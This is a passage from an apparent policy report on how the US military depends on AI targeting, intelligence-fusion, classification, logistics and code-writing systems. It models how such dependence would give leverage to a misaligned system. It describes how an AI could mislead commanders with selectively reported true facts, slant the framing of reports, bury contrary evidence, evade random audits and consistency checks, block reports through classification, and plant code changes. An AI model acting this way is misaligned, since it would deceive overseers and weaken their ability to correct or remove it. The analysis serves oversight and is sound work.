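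The pace of strikes is also a poor guide to how long people spent on any one target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the United States has compiled lists of fixed targets in Iran over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise them. Reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A bunker that raised no doubts in ten years of reviews may need only a short check on the day. Sources may also use the figure of 1,000 for different things. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* reports that Maven produced more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, and commanders may not have taken all of them.

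### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, at least 123 of them children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175 deaths. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by about 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings, but the main American targeting database still listed the site as military.

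The published accounts agree that the record was out of date, but they differ on how far AI was to blame. In March, officials told the New York Times that people, rather than new technology, had probably caused the error. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Times report, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed people. He argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. American forces have made comparable errors before. Crootof (2026) cites two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians.

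In September, Bloomberg published an account that gave AI a larger role, drawing on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that, in Bloomberg's account, the investigators found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Erfan, who writes an openly partisan newsletter, relays more of the account. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no official with that job reviewed the site. Some of the command's staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, but it did not do so here.

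Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. Erfan interprets this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike, but Palantir would also have had reason to add the function if its customer had never asked for one and had only just realized it was needed.

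Claude's part is equally unclear. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic says Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up target lists. But The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The March and September accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. People failed to keep the record up to date, and haste and trust in the software then made it less likely that anyone would catch the mistake. The evidence that haste and trust in the software contributed is weaker. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) and reports from several other outlets repeat this claim, but they largely rely on one Bloomberg article, which nobody outside the government can check against the investigators' report.

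Nothing about Minab points to a misaligned system. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff were relying on Maven for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform. Nobody had to sign an order delegating that check. A misaligned system given the same trust could let through whatever its operators wrongly assumed it was screening out.

The harm would also be hard to add up afterwards. When Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, asked about American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. A commander who doesn't know which strikes a faulty system influenced can't weigh the harm it caused against the drawbacks of removing it.

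### Lavender and the Gospel

The most specific public claims about review times concern the war in Gaza. Israel's military has used the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to strike, and Lavender, which reportedly marks people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new AI system, widely taken to be the Gospel, produced 100 in a day.

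In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. According to the investigation, the army checked a sample by hand, found Lavender right about 90% of the time, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

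The Israeli military disputes this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the requirements of international law and its own rules. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the officers are anonymous and the military has not opened its records. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) count Lavender among the AI systems already in service for command and targeting. They too think such systems can fall outside rules written for autonomous weapons.

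If the officers' account is accurate, one person working nonstop could have cleared all 37,000 names in under nine days. At 20 minutes a name, it would have taken more than 500 days. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though the military did not attack everyone on the list.

On this account, Lavender gained its influence because commanders ordered officers to rely on it, not because of anything the software did. The reported check would catch only one kind of mistake, a woman on a list of men. A misaligned system could pass it while being wrong about everything else, such as a man's rank or whether he belongs to an armed group at all. A longer review would help only if the officer used it to examine evidence from outside the system, and even then automation bias might lead him to explain away any conflicting evidence.

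### Agents, swarms and a new command

In its makers' demonstrations, Maven moves to the next step when a person clicks. The Pentagon is now working on software that may need fewer clicks. Its AI strategy of January 2026 includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to executing the kill chain. Another project, Swarm Forge, brings combat units and technology companies together to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI.

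An AI agent could find a launcher, confirm its identity, choose an aircraft and draft the order before asking anyone for approval. A human would still authorise the strike, so the rule about who may use force need not change. But that one approval would cover four steps that people used to review separately. If the agent had made a mistake in finding the launcher, the approving officer would see it only as an assumption in the finished plan.

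Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a four-star officer will lead it and that it will have "service-like authorities", which should bring equipment buying closer to operational use. Each armed service will also set up a component command under it, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The new command needs legislation from Congress. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial capability. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the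 authorities he already has if Congress does not act.

The approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. It does not specify how much authority software will hold, and the Pentagon has not publicly settled that question for Agent Network or Swarm Forge either. It is not known whether one human approval will cover a single drone or a whole swarm, or whether software may redirect a drone to a different target after a person has approved the first. It is also not known who could halt a swarm in flight, or what would happen to the mission if they did. The Pentagon's approval rules for autonomous weapons do not settle these questions for a command that doesn't yet exist.

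### What holds this leverage down

In every published account of Maven, a human orders the strike. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wants to change that. Requiring a human order blocks most of what a misaligned system could trigger. It protects much less against a system that withholds targets, because an officer can't order a strike on a launcher she doesn't know about.

Release authority is also a weaker safeguard when the officer can't follow how the system reached its recommendation. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether her control is still meaningful then. In a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished, Palantir's Louis Mosley called Maven a "support tool". Asked about commanders who might tell their officers to rubber-stamp its output under time pressure, he said that was a question for the company's military customers,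 who set the policy.

Physical custody of munitions is a stronger limit, at least on threats. Ground crews load the bombs and ships' crews look after the missiles, and a targeting system at headquarters can do neither. It would therefore be very hard for the system to turn weapons on its operators, which removes its most frightening threat. It could still withhold its work. A commander who controls every bomb in the theatre may still tolerate a fault in Maven, because without it she would have targets for only a tenth of the bombs. Custody will also be a weaker limit on armed drones that wait in the air, since nobody is next to them when the software chooses a target.

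Finally, many platforms do not share software, so a fault in Maven does not automatically spread to a submarine or to an artillery battery with its own fire-control computer. A force can fall back on the systems the fault has not reached. This limit is largely accidental. The Pentagon has been trying since 2019 to connect its sensors and weapons across all the services, but in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the work. The services were duplicating one another's efforts, and restrictive rules kept them from sharing data.

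But separate systems can keep information from the people who need it. At Minab, the analyst's note about the school was in a system that did not feed the targeting database, and connecting the two might have saved the children. The Pentagon has good reason to connect its systems, and its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management network to do so. If this succeeds, a correction entered once will reach everyone who needs it, but faults will spread just as widely.

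## Reliance on one system for intelligence

An intelligence system is harder to check than a battle-management system. If a commander suspects that her battle-management system is flying the reserve tankers, she can send someone to the runway to count them. But she can't see an enemy brigade across the border, and if one system supplies nearly everything she knows about it, she has to judge that system largely by its own reports.

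### From sensor to picture

Suppose a commander wants to know whether an enemy brigade is about to attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) describes how her staff would find out. They break the question into narrower ones, such as where the brigade's fuel trucks are, and send aircraft or satellites to collect images and signals. Specialists turn the raw data into a form that analysts can use. Analysts compare it with what they already have, weigh the reliability of each source and decide what it means. The manual uses the term "intelligence fusion" for doing this across all the sources at once. The commander receives a finished assessment, perhaps a page long.

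Almost everything the sensors recorded has been filtered out by then, and AI increasingly helps decide what stays. This selection starts with where the sensors point. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has added more than 200 to its fleet in two years. Its director expects the fleet to outgrow what human operators can manage (Scolese, 2026, *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*). The office is fielding AI agents to coordinate its systems, and it wants some of these agents to look for gaps in its knowledge and direct satellites to fill them.

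The next step is filtering, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery, uses its own version of Maven for this. The agency took over the imagery side of the project in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Whitworth (2025), speaking as the agency's director, put the number of detections at millions a day in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants similar help. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* that its cybersecurity chief expects AI to speed up tasks that now take days or weeks.

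Software can then combine, rank and summarise what is left. Scolese's office gives analysts generative AI tools that summarise large volumes of data, and it sends troops intelligence that is already fused.

A headquarters with many sensors can still depend on one system for its intelligence. If images and intercepts are combined only in the fusion software, a fault there affects the commander's whole view, even if the data come from 200 satellites. Different agencies run the collection programmes, which can keep a fault in one from spreading to the others but doesn't protect against a fault in the software that combines their data.

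### Judging a system by its own reports

To apply the removal-cost model, the commander has to estimate how much harm a system is doing, how long the campaign will last and how dangerous it would be to switch. For a planning system, she can get much of this information from other sources. For example, pilots notice when a tanker doesn't arrive. But an intelligence system may itself supply most of the evidence for these estimates, because how long the enemy can hold out and how likely he is to attack during the switch are both intelligence judgments.

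The headquarters with no fallback would lose 250 units by removing the system, including 50 from the changeover. Suppose 30 of those 50 come from a 10% chance of an attack during the switch that would do 300 units of damage. If the system's reports make that chance look like 40%, the expected damage appears to rise from 30 units to 120, and the total loss from removal appears to rise to 340. With 50 days left, the commander would then tolerate 340/50 = 6.8 units of harm a day, up from 5. If the reports also hide half the harm, the system can do 13.6 units a day before she removes it, which is more than the 10 units a day it is worth.

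Training that penalized missed attacks much more heavily than false alarms could produce a system that exaggerates threats. The exaggeration would make the system harder to remove, even if it wasn't trying to stay in service.

Ordinary quality control may not catch the problem. According to the Air Force manual, assessment of intelligence operations "relies on product satisfaction, as determined by the user". A user can tell whether a report was clear and arrived on time, but often can't tell whether it left something out. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that decision-support systems may give operators the answers they want, for instance by understating civilian harm. Users might rate such a system very highly.

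The commander does have some other evidence, since reports from patrols, allies and newspapers may reach her without passing through the system. If a brigade attacks after weeks of reassuring reports, she learns that the reports were wrong, but only once the attack has begun. False alarms are harder to detect, because a predicted attack that doesn't happen may have been deterred. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay on the National Defense University's website that gives their own views, Annett and Giordano (2026) add that a command that uses its data systems both to inform decisions and to measure their effects may infer results that nobody has observed.

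### Steering a decision with true reports

Economists would call the commander's difficulty a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more and may want something different. Firms respond by paying for results, auditing accounts and dismissing agents who fail. These remedies need evidence that the agent doesn't control, which is why firms don't let managers audit themselves.

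An agent can mislead its principal without saying anything false by disclosing only some of what it knows. Suppose an AI system holds 20 independent reports bearing on whether a brigade will attack. Eight point to an attack, such as fuel trucks moving forward, and twelve point away from one, such as soldiers going on leave. Suppose each sign of an attack doubles the odds and each contrary sign halves them. Starting from even odds, the 20 reports give odds of 1 to 16, or about a 6% chance of attack. If the system's summary leaves out eight of the contrary reports, everything the commander reads is still true, but the remaining 12 reports give odds of 16 to 1, or about a 94% chance.

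In theory, a commander could guard against selective reporting by treating omissions as evidence. If she knew that the system held 20 reports and she had seen 12, she could ask for the rest or assume that they supported the opposite conclusion. Usually she doesn't know how many there are. An omission also isn't suspicious in itself, because the system is meant to leave out most of the material.

An AI system can have the same effect as withholding a report just by ranking it low, because a commander who has time to read only three pages won't see a contrary report on page 40.

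Framing affects how she interprets the reports she does read. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who reads either that 70% of patients improve or that 30% suffer adverse effects. In the study, 162 people with medical training or experience answered medical licensing questions, first alone and then after reading an AI analysis. In about 2.8% of cases, a participant switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. When the participant's first answer and the model were both right, this happened 5.6% of the time. One participant abandoned a correct answer after fixing on a single phrase in the analysis.

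The models in that experiment were not trying to mislead anyone, so the figures don't measure how far a misaligned system could push people. The human part of the study also relied on participants' own explanations to link their changes of mind to the wording, which is weaker evidence than comparing two wordings would have been.

AI summaries can accidentally change the framing of a source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested four small or older models on news interviews and product reviews. Most of them changed the framing in about 15% of summaries, and one did so in 34.5%. Newer models may do better, but accidental changes at close to these rates would make a deliberate slant hard to distinguish from error.

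Annett and Giordano argue that ranking, framing and narrowing constrain independent judgment, so that the human becomes more of a supervisor than a decision-maker. Their essay includes no measurements. The medical experiment gives some support to their claim about framing, but doctors answering exam questions are in a very different situation from officers in a war.

### Machine-generated intelligence and AI classification

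Some American intelligence now reaches its readers without any human analyst working on it. In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA was labelling such products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that he wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know what they were reading so they could ask questions. The label distinguishes between software that analysed the image and software that sent out the result.

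The label is a useful warning, and NGA deserves some credit for it. But it describes how a product was made, so readers can't tell from it what the product is missing. Software also generates the label. Whitworth said that a human may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and safe navigation, which would cover the question about the brigade.

The Pentagon is also about to test AI for managing access to information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo of 5 October in which the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, orders a small trial of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which are the first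 rulings on whether information is secret and how secret it is. In late November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout was under way.

Control over classification can give an AI system leverage because the system can block reports from other sources before they reach a commander. Suppose a human analyst writes that a brigade's soldiers have gone on leave, and a faulty system classifies her note above the level that the planning staff may read. The note is intact, but the planners never see it, and anyone who asks why will learn that the rules forbid it. A system that held the only authoritative record of what is secret, and why, would also be hard to remove.

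The case for ACME rests on the failings of the current process, in which hundreds of officials make the rulings with outdated software. An Air Force notice blames that process for high error rates and frequent over-classification, and the backlog on paper is about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could help information reach allies who need it. He also worried that AI could misclassify material faster than people do, and that an enemy could piece together a secret from releases that are harmless individually. The Pentagon did not immediately say which models the trial would use. ACME's influence will depend largely on whether officials keep making the rulings themselves or start approving its suggestions without reading them.

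### The odds of catching a distortion

Headquarters can audit an intelligence system by checking some of its reports against an independent source. Suppose staff check a share p of the reports, chosen at random, and a check always exposes a distorted one. Each distorted report escapes with probability 1 − p, so all ten of ten distorted reports escape with probability (1 − p)^10. The chance of catching at least one is

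1 − (1 − p)^10

This is about 18% if staff check 2% of reports and 65% if they check 10%. They would have to check about 26% to reach 95%.

Random checks are much better at exposing repeated distortions than at catching a single decisive one. If the system distorts ten reports every day, checking a random 2% of reports has a 76% chance of catching at least one within a week. But if it distorts a single report, on the night before the brigade moves, the same check has a 2% chance of catching it.

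The formula assumes that the system can't tell which reports staff will check. If it can, it could distort only the reports they won't check. The formula covers distorted reports but not omissions, since staff can't sample a report that doesn't exist. To find omissions, they have to sample the raw data, which is much larger. Checking 2% of 1,000 reports means 20 checks a day, while checking 2% of a million detections means 20,000, which would take 1,000 hours at three minutes each.

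A second source may not be independent of the first. The Air Force manual warns of circular reporting, in which agencies pass on one another's information until a single report can look like several. Two sensors can also share a weakness. A drone and the aircraft sent to check it may report the same wrong location if both rely on the same falsified GPS signal. Damien Tyrrell of the drone company Shield AI said in SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) that false data a system accepts as valid is worse than no data.

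Sharing an AI model is a newer version of this problem, and using different models only partly solves it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

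Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the damage. If one model accepts a share a of false claims, a second accepts a share b, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept a share

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

If a = 10%, b = 5% and the errors are unrelated, both models accept the same 0.5% of false claims, so the second model misses one in twenty of the first one's mistakes. If the errors overlap as much as possible, both accept the same 5% and the second model misses half. In one measurement, Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Putting those values into both formulas gives a rough idea of how many of the first model's mistakes each kind of checker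 would catch.

| Checker | Mistakes it recognises | Chance of catching one of ten, checking 2% | Checking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source that is always right | 100% | 18% | 65% |
| Model with unrelated errors | 95% | 17% | 63% |
| Model from a different family | 78% | 15% | 56% |
| Model from the same family | 71% | 13% | 52% |
| Model that shares every error it can | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Copy that passes every distortion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

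Choosing a model from a different family raises the chance by only about four percentage points in the 10% check. Gorbett and colleagues also found that using different families made little difference to how often two models accepted the same falsehood. But these figures describe honest mistakes. If the first system distorts reports because of an aim it picked up in training, a copy might have the same aim and pass everything. In that case, a different model would raise the chance by far more than four points.

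Staff can catch some errors without an outside source. They can ask the system whether a brigade moved north and, separately, whether it moved south from the same place on the same night. If the system says yes to both, at least one answer is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to measure the minimum error that two models must share. The method fails when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are then consistent. A system that misled its operators on purpose would presumably try to keep its answers consistent.

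### Whether AI fusion is still worth it

AI may well give a commander a more accurate picture than people would. Human analysts also omit, rank and frame information, and they get tired. In the medical experiment, participants answered 45.7% of questions correctly on their own and 57.5% after reading the AI analysis, so the analysis helped far more than it harmed. Whitworth reported that software for sorting maritime safety messages had reduced data-entry errors by 35%.

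Fusion can also find things that no single source reveals. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Reconnaissance Office combined intercepted signals with satellite images to locate roadside bombs, and Scolese credits the programme with saving countless lives. Bomb-disposal teams could check the results by going to the spot. Scolese concedes that the results of other kinds of fusion are "not always immediately verifiable" and often rest on measurements that an enemy has tried to obscure. He also says that explaining how a model reached its output is an open area of research.

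A commander would be foolish to refuse a system that is right more often than her staff. But its accuracy also makes it harder to remove, because she would lose more each day without it. Its record of accuracy also gives her good reason to believe its next report, even if that report is distorted. Human analysts have biases too, but a hundred of them are unlikely to share one, while a single system can put the same bias into every assessment.

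Keeping a human check on the system's intelligence takes many staff. In the exercises with Maven, 20 people matched the work of a cell of more than 2,000, so duplicating all of that work by hand would cancel nearly all of the saving. Checking only a sample of reports needs fewer people. If checking a report takes as much work as producing it by hand, a 10% sample needs about 200 people and a 2% sample about 40. Even 40 is twice the size of the cell they would be checking, and a commander short of staff will be tempted to reassign them.

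People who can do the checking may also become hard to find. At an intelligence conference in May 2026, John Wilson of the University of Southern California asked how anyone would become a senior analyst if AI removed the junior posts, SpaceWatch.Global reports. Checking reports by hand might help, since it would give beginners real cases to learn from. NGA will also depend on outsiders for its models. Its deputy director said at the same conference that the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models from scratch.

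Independent sensors are sometimes easier to get than independent analysts. NGA runs a web service that gives more than 400,000 users access to commercial satellite images, so a staff officer who doubts a report about a brigade may be able to look at its vehicle park herself. Intercepted communications are much harder to get from a second supplier. Even with images, if an AI agent chose where to point the satellite for the only recent one, she still depends on that system unless somebody at the headquarters can request a different image without going through it.

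## Control over supply, maintenance and software

Supply should be easier to check than intelligence, because a commander can send someone to measure the fuel in her own tanks. A force with full stores can also do without a faulty supply system for a while. But shortages are so common in war that staff may not suspect the software when one occurs.

### What logistics staff decide, and what AI does

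Logistics staff decide how much fuel, ammunition and food to keep at each base, which ships or trucks carry them, which broken vehicle to repair first, and which unit gets a spare part when two need it. These choices limit what a commander can do. If the last brake parts go to another division, she can't use the trucks that need them.

In the United States, AI already recommends many of these decisions, and software makes some of the smaller ones alone. Ordering is the most automated. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for the armed forces, handles about 10,000 automated contract orders a day, according to Nextgov's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency’s end-to-end operations, CIO says* (2025). Its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, wants fewer of these orders to need human correction. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel,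 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" running autonomously. Some of them may be simpler than that label suggests. Six months earlier, *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) described bots that the agency's staff had built for repetitive tasks as robotic process automation, which usually means software that follows fixed steps and so can malfunction but can't pursue an aim of its own.

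AI also helps decide what to store and where. The Army command that supplies forces in the Pacific can't afford to keep everything close to a possible war, so it uses AI to help choose what to keep there, according to Defense One's *Army using AI, robot boats for Pacific logistics* (2026). The Marines in the same region are testing Tagup's Manifest platform, which compares supply plans by their effect on readiness, cost and risk. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that gathering the data by hand can take several days, and that the Marines hope to do it in hours.

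The Army is testing an AI assistant that answers soldiers' repair questions from 200 to 250 digitised manuals. Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*, reports that early versions invented many answers, so the developers made the AI pull text directly from the manuals. Soldiers also use it to record faults, which supervisors check, and supply clerks use it to see stocks and collect the requests that lead to parts orders.

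Larger systems are coming. The Army is paying a Palantir subsidiary $48.1 million for software that will track ammunition from production to use and replace nine older systems (Terrill, 2026, *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). The software company DEFCON AI has announced a five-year, $115 million prototype agreement for Marine Corps logistics.

### Days of supply

Logisticians measure stocks in days of supply, meaning how long a unit could continue at its current rate of use without a delivery. If the supply system is disrupted, a unit with ten days of fuel can keep operating for ten days, while one that relies on daily deliveries will run short by the next day.

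In the removal-cost model, a stock shortens the time that a force actually goes without. Suppose it takes T days to restore deliveries by other means, and the unit holds S days of supply. If S is less than T, the removal cost becomes

R = v(T − S) + K

and if the stock lasts as long as the repair, only K is left. With the figures for the headquarters that has no fallback (10 units lost a day, 20 days to recover, 50 for the changeover), the stock makes a large difference.

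| Days of supply held | R | Harm tolerated per day over 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 5 |
| 10 | 150 | 3 |
| 20 | 50 | 1 |

The formula leaves out the work of refilling the stock afterwards and covers only one item at a time. A unit with ten days of fuel and two days of water can ignore the supply system for only two days.

Large stocks are expensive, so an efficient supply system keeps stocks small. In *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, Lawrence (2026) reports that General Randall Reed, who leads U.S. Transportation Command, calls this reliance on just-in-time delivery a "self-induced vulnerability". His concern was enemies who study and disrupt deliveries, but small stocks also give a faulty supply system more leverage.

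AI may shrink stocks further. Tagup says its platform cut the amount of materiel handled in Marine medical logistics by 30% "with no compromise to readiness". That is a vendor's figure, and materiel handled is not the same as stock held. But if a similar tool cut a ten-day fuel stock to seven days, R in the example would rise from 150 to 180. A system trained to reduce waste might do this because it counts idle fuel as waste. Its extra leverage would be a by-product, and everyone would probably welcome the savings until the first disruption.

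### Shortages that look like ordinary friction

A supply system can gain leverage without stopping deliveries. Suppose the unit starts with ten days of fuel and the system replaces only 95% of what the unit burns each day. After 100 days the unit has five days of fuel left, and R has risen from 150 to 200.

If an AI system cut a unit's fuel deliveries by 5%, staff might take a long time to notice, because breakdowns and flooded roads make deliveries vary anyway. Suppose the standard deviation of daily deliveries is 20% of a day's fuel. After n days the unit is missing 0.05n days of fuel, while chance alone typically moves the total by 0.2√n. The missing fuel doesn't reach twice the typical chance variation until day 64. By then the unit has lost 3.2 days of fuel, and staff who notice the shortage still have to find its cause.

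The F-35 fighter shows how many causes a drop in aircraft availability can have. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44%. Officials blamed scarce spare parts, slow repair depots, corrosion and new aircraft that arrived before their software was ready, among other things. If a supply algorithm had caused two of those 23 percentage points by steering parts to the wrong bases, auditors would have struggled to separate its effect from the other causes, though nobody has suggested that this happened.

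Reed's remedy for predictable supply lines could make such faults even harder to see. He wants AI to help replace those lines with "randomized push logistics". In push logistics, headquarters sends supplies according to a forecast, without waiting for a unit to request them. Random routes should make convoys harder to ambush. But a unit that made no request has nothing to compare with what arrived, and without a timetable it can't tell that a truck is late. Staff could still check deliveries by counting supplies at both ends of the journey and keeping the totals outside the system.

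### The F-35's logistics system

The F-35's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) is the best-documented case of a force depending on logistics software. ALIS was ordinary software that had no aims, made no threats and did nothing to protect itself, so it is evidence only about dependence.

ALIS, the F-35's logistics system, supported mission planning, maintenance, the supply of parts and the training records of pilots and mechanics. Under F-35 policy, an aircraft could be cleared for flight only if ALIS held a complete set of electronic records for certain parts. These records show, for instance, how many hours of life a part has left.

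*F-35 Sustainment* (Maurer, 2020), GAO's testimony to Congress, describes problems with the records in ALIS, the F-35's logistics system. Users at all five American bases that GAO's auditors consulted said that records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing, so ALIS signalled that aircraft should stay on the ground when mechanics knew they were safe to fly. At one base, this caused up to 400 problems a week in 2019.

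Crews at all five bases worked around ALIS by keeping their own records outside it, some in spreadsheets. People at one base estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year on this, roughly the work of three to five full-time staff. Squadron leaders also overruled the system. At one base they commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 faulty records, and one commander said that in wartime his squadron would fly with bad ALIS data and accept the risk. Users worried that people who ignored false alarms every day would eventually ignore a real one.

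Day to day, ALIS had less control over a squadron than the rules implied, because a mechanic could inspect the part and a commander could take responsibility for flying. The squadron would have had more trouble overruling a system that had sent the part to another base.

Getting a better system was much harder than overruling ALIS. In 2014 GAO recommended that the Pentagon define how well ALIS ought to perform. Six years later, testers were still checking only whether each version was better than the last. One base calculated that ALIS problems had grounded its aircraft for 16,221 hours in a year, or 2% of possible flight hours, but that figure left out the times commanders flew anyway. Only one other base kept such figures. The Pentagon did not show that it had a process for measuring the replacement's performance until April 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020, since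 updated). So for most of ALIS's life, nobody could have weighed the harm it did across the fleet against the cost of removing it.

The government also depended on contractors to understand and fix the system. ALIS didn't share solutions between bases, so squadrons asked contractors about problems that others might already have solved. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon had expected ALIS to cost about $17 billion, but the programme office could not tell GAO how much it had spent. When the Pentagon began planning a replacement, it had not decided how to divide the work between itself and Lockheed Martin, the main contractor. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) found that the Pentagon wanted to take over more F-35 maintenance from contractors but had no plan for doing so. GAO's 2026 report still listed technical data, usually the design and repair information needed to work on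 equipment, among the programme's problems. This evidence concerns the aircraft more than ALIS itself, but a government without such information will find it hard to repair a system or hire another company to do it.

The replacement for ALIS, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), has taken more than six years so far. The Pentagon started the redesign in January 2020 and two years later had installed the first 14 sets of new hardware, according to Defense Daily. ALIS was still in use in fiscal year 2025, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin received a further $47.6 million order that included work on the transition, according to Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026).

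ALIS has remained in use for six years since the decision to replace it. That period is not an estimate of T, because the aircraft kept flying with ALIS and nobody had to restore the work in a hurry. A wartime government might move much faster. It is also unclear how new the replacement, ODIN, will be, since the plan is to run ALIS software on it. The testing office wants the programme to confirm that security fixes work in ALIS before moving the software across. Otherwise, ODIN could inherit ALIS's faults.

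Other countries share this dependence. The F-35 programme has seven partner nations, and its members share a supply chain, including spare parts and repair depots. Nearly 100 rules divide the costs between them, and departing from a rule requires the consent of every country it affects. An air force that found a serious fault in the shared logistics system would probably struggle to replace it alone.

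### AI-written military software

Every system described so far runs on code, and AI now writes some of the Pentagon's code. An instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, directs Pentagon organisations to use AI to modernise their software and deliver it faster. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes the conditions. Developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and review it for errors and security flaws before adding it to a system. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. Developers remain accountable for the result, and each project must keep a record of the models it used to write or test its software.

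An AI system that writes code can influence decisions it has no authority to make. For example, a coding assistant fixing an error in how a supply program handles dates might also change the minimum fuel reserve from ten days to seven. Every base that uses the program would then hold less fuel, even though the assistant has no authority over fuel and might lose access to the program that afternoon.

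Switching the assistant off doesn't bring the fuel back, because engineers still have to find the code it wrote, work out what each piece does and replace the bad parts while the programs are in use. The required record of models should make this quicker by showing where to look. The same instruction also encourages different parts of the Pentagon to reuse one another's software. Reuse saves a lot of work, but it could spread a single bad change to programs whose owners have never heard of the assistant.

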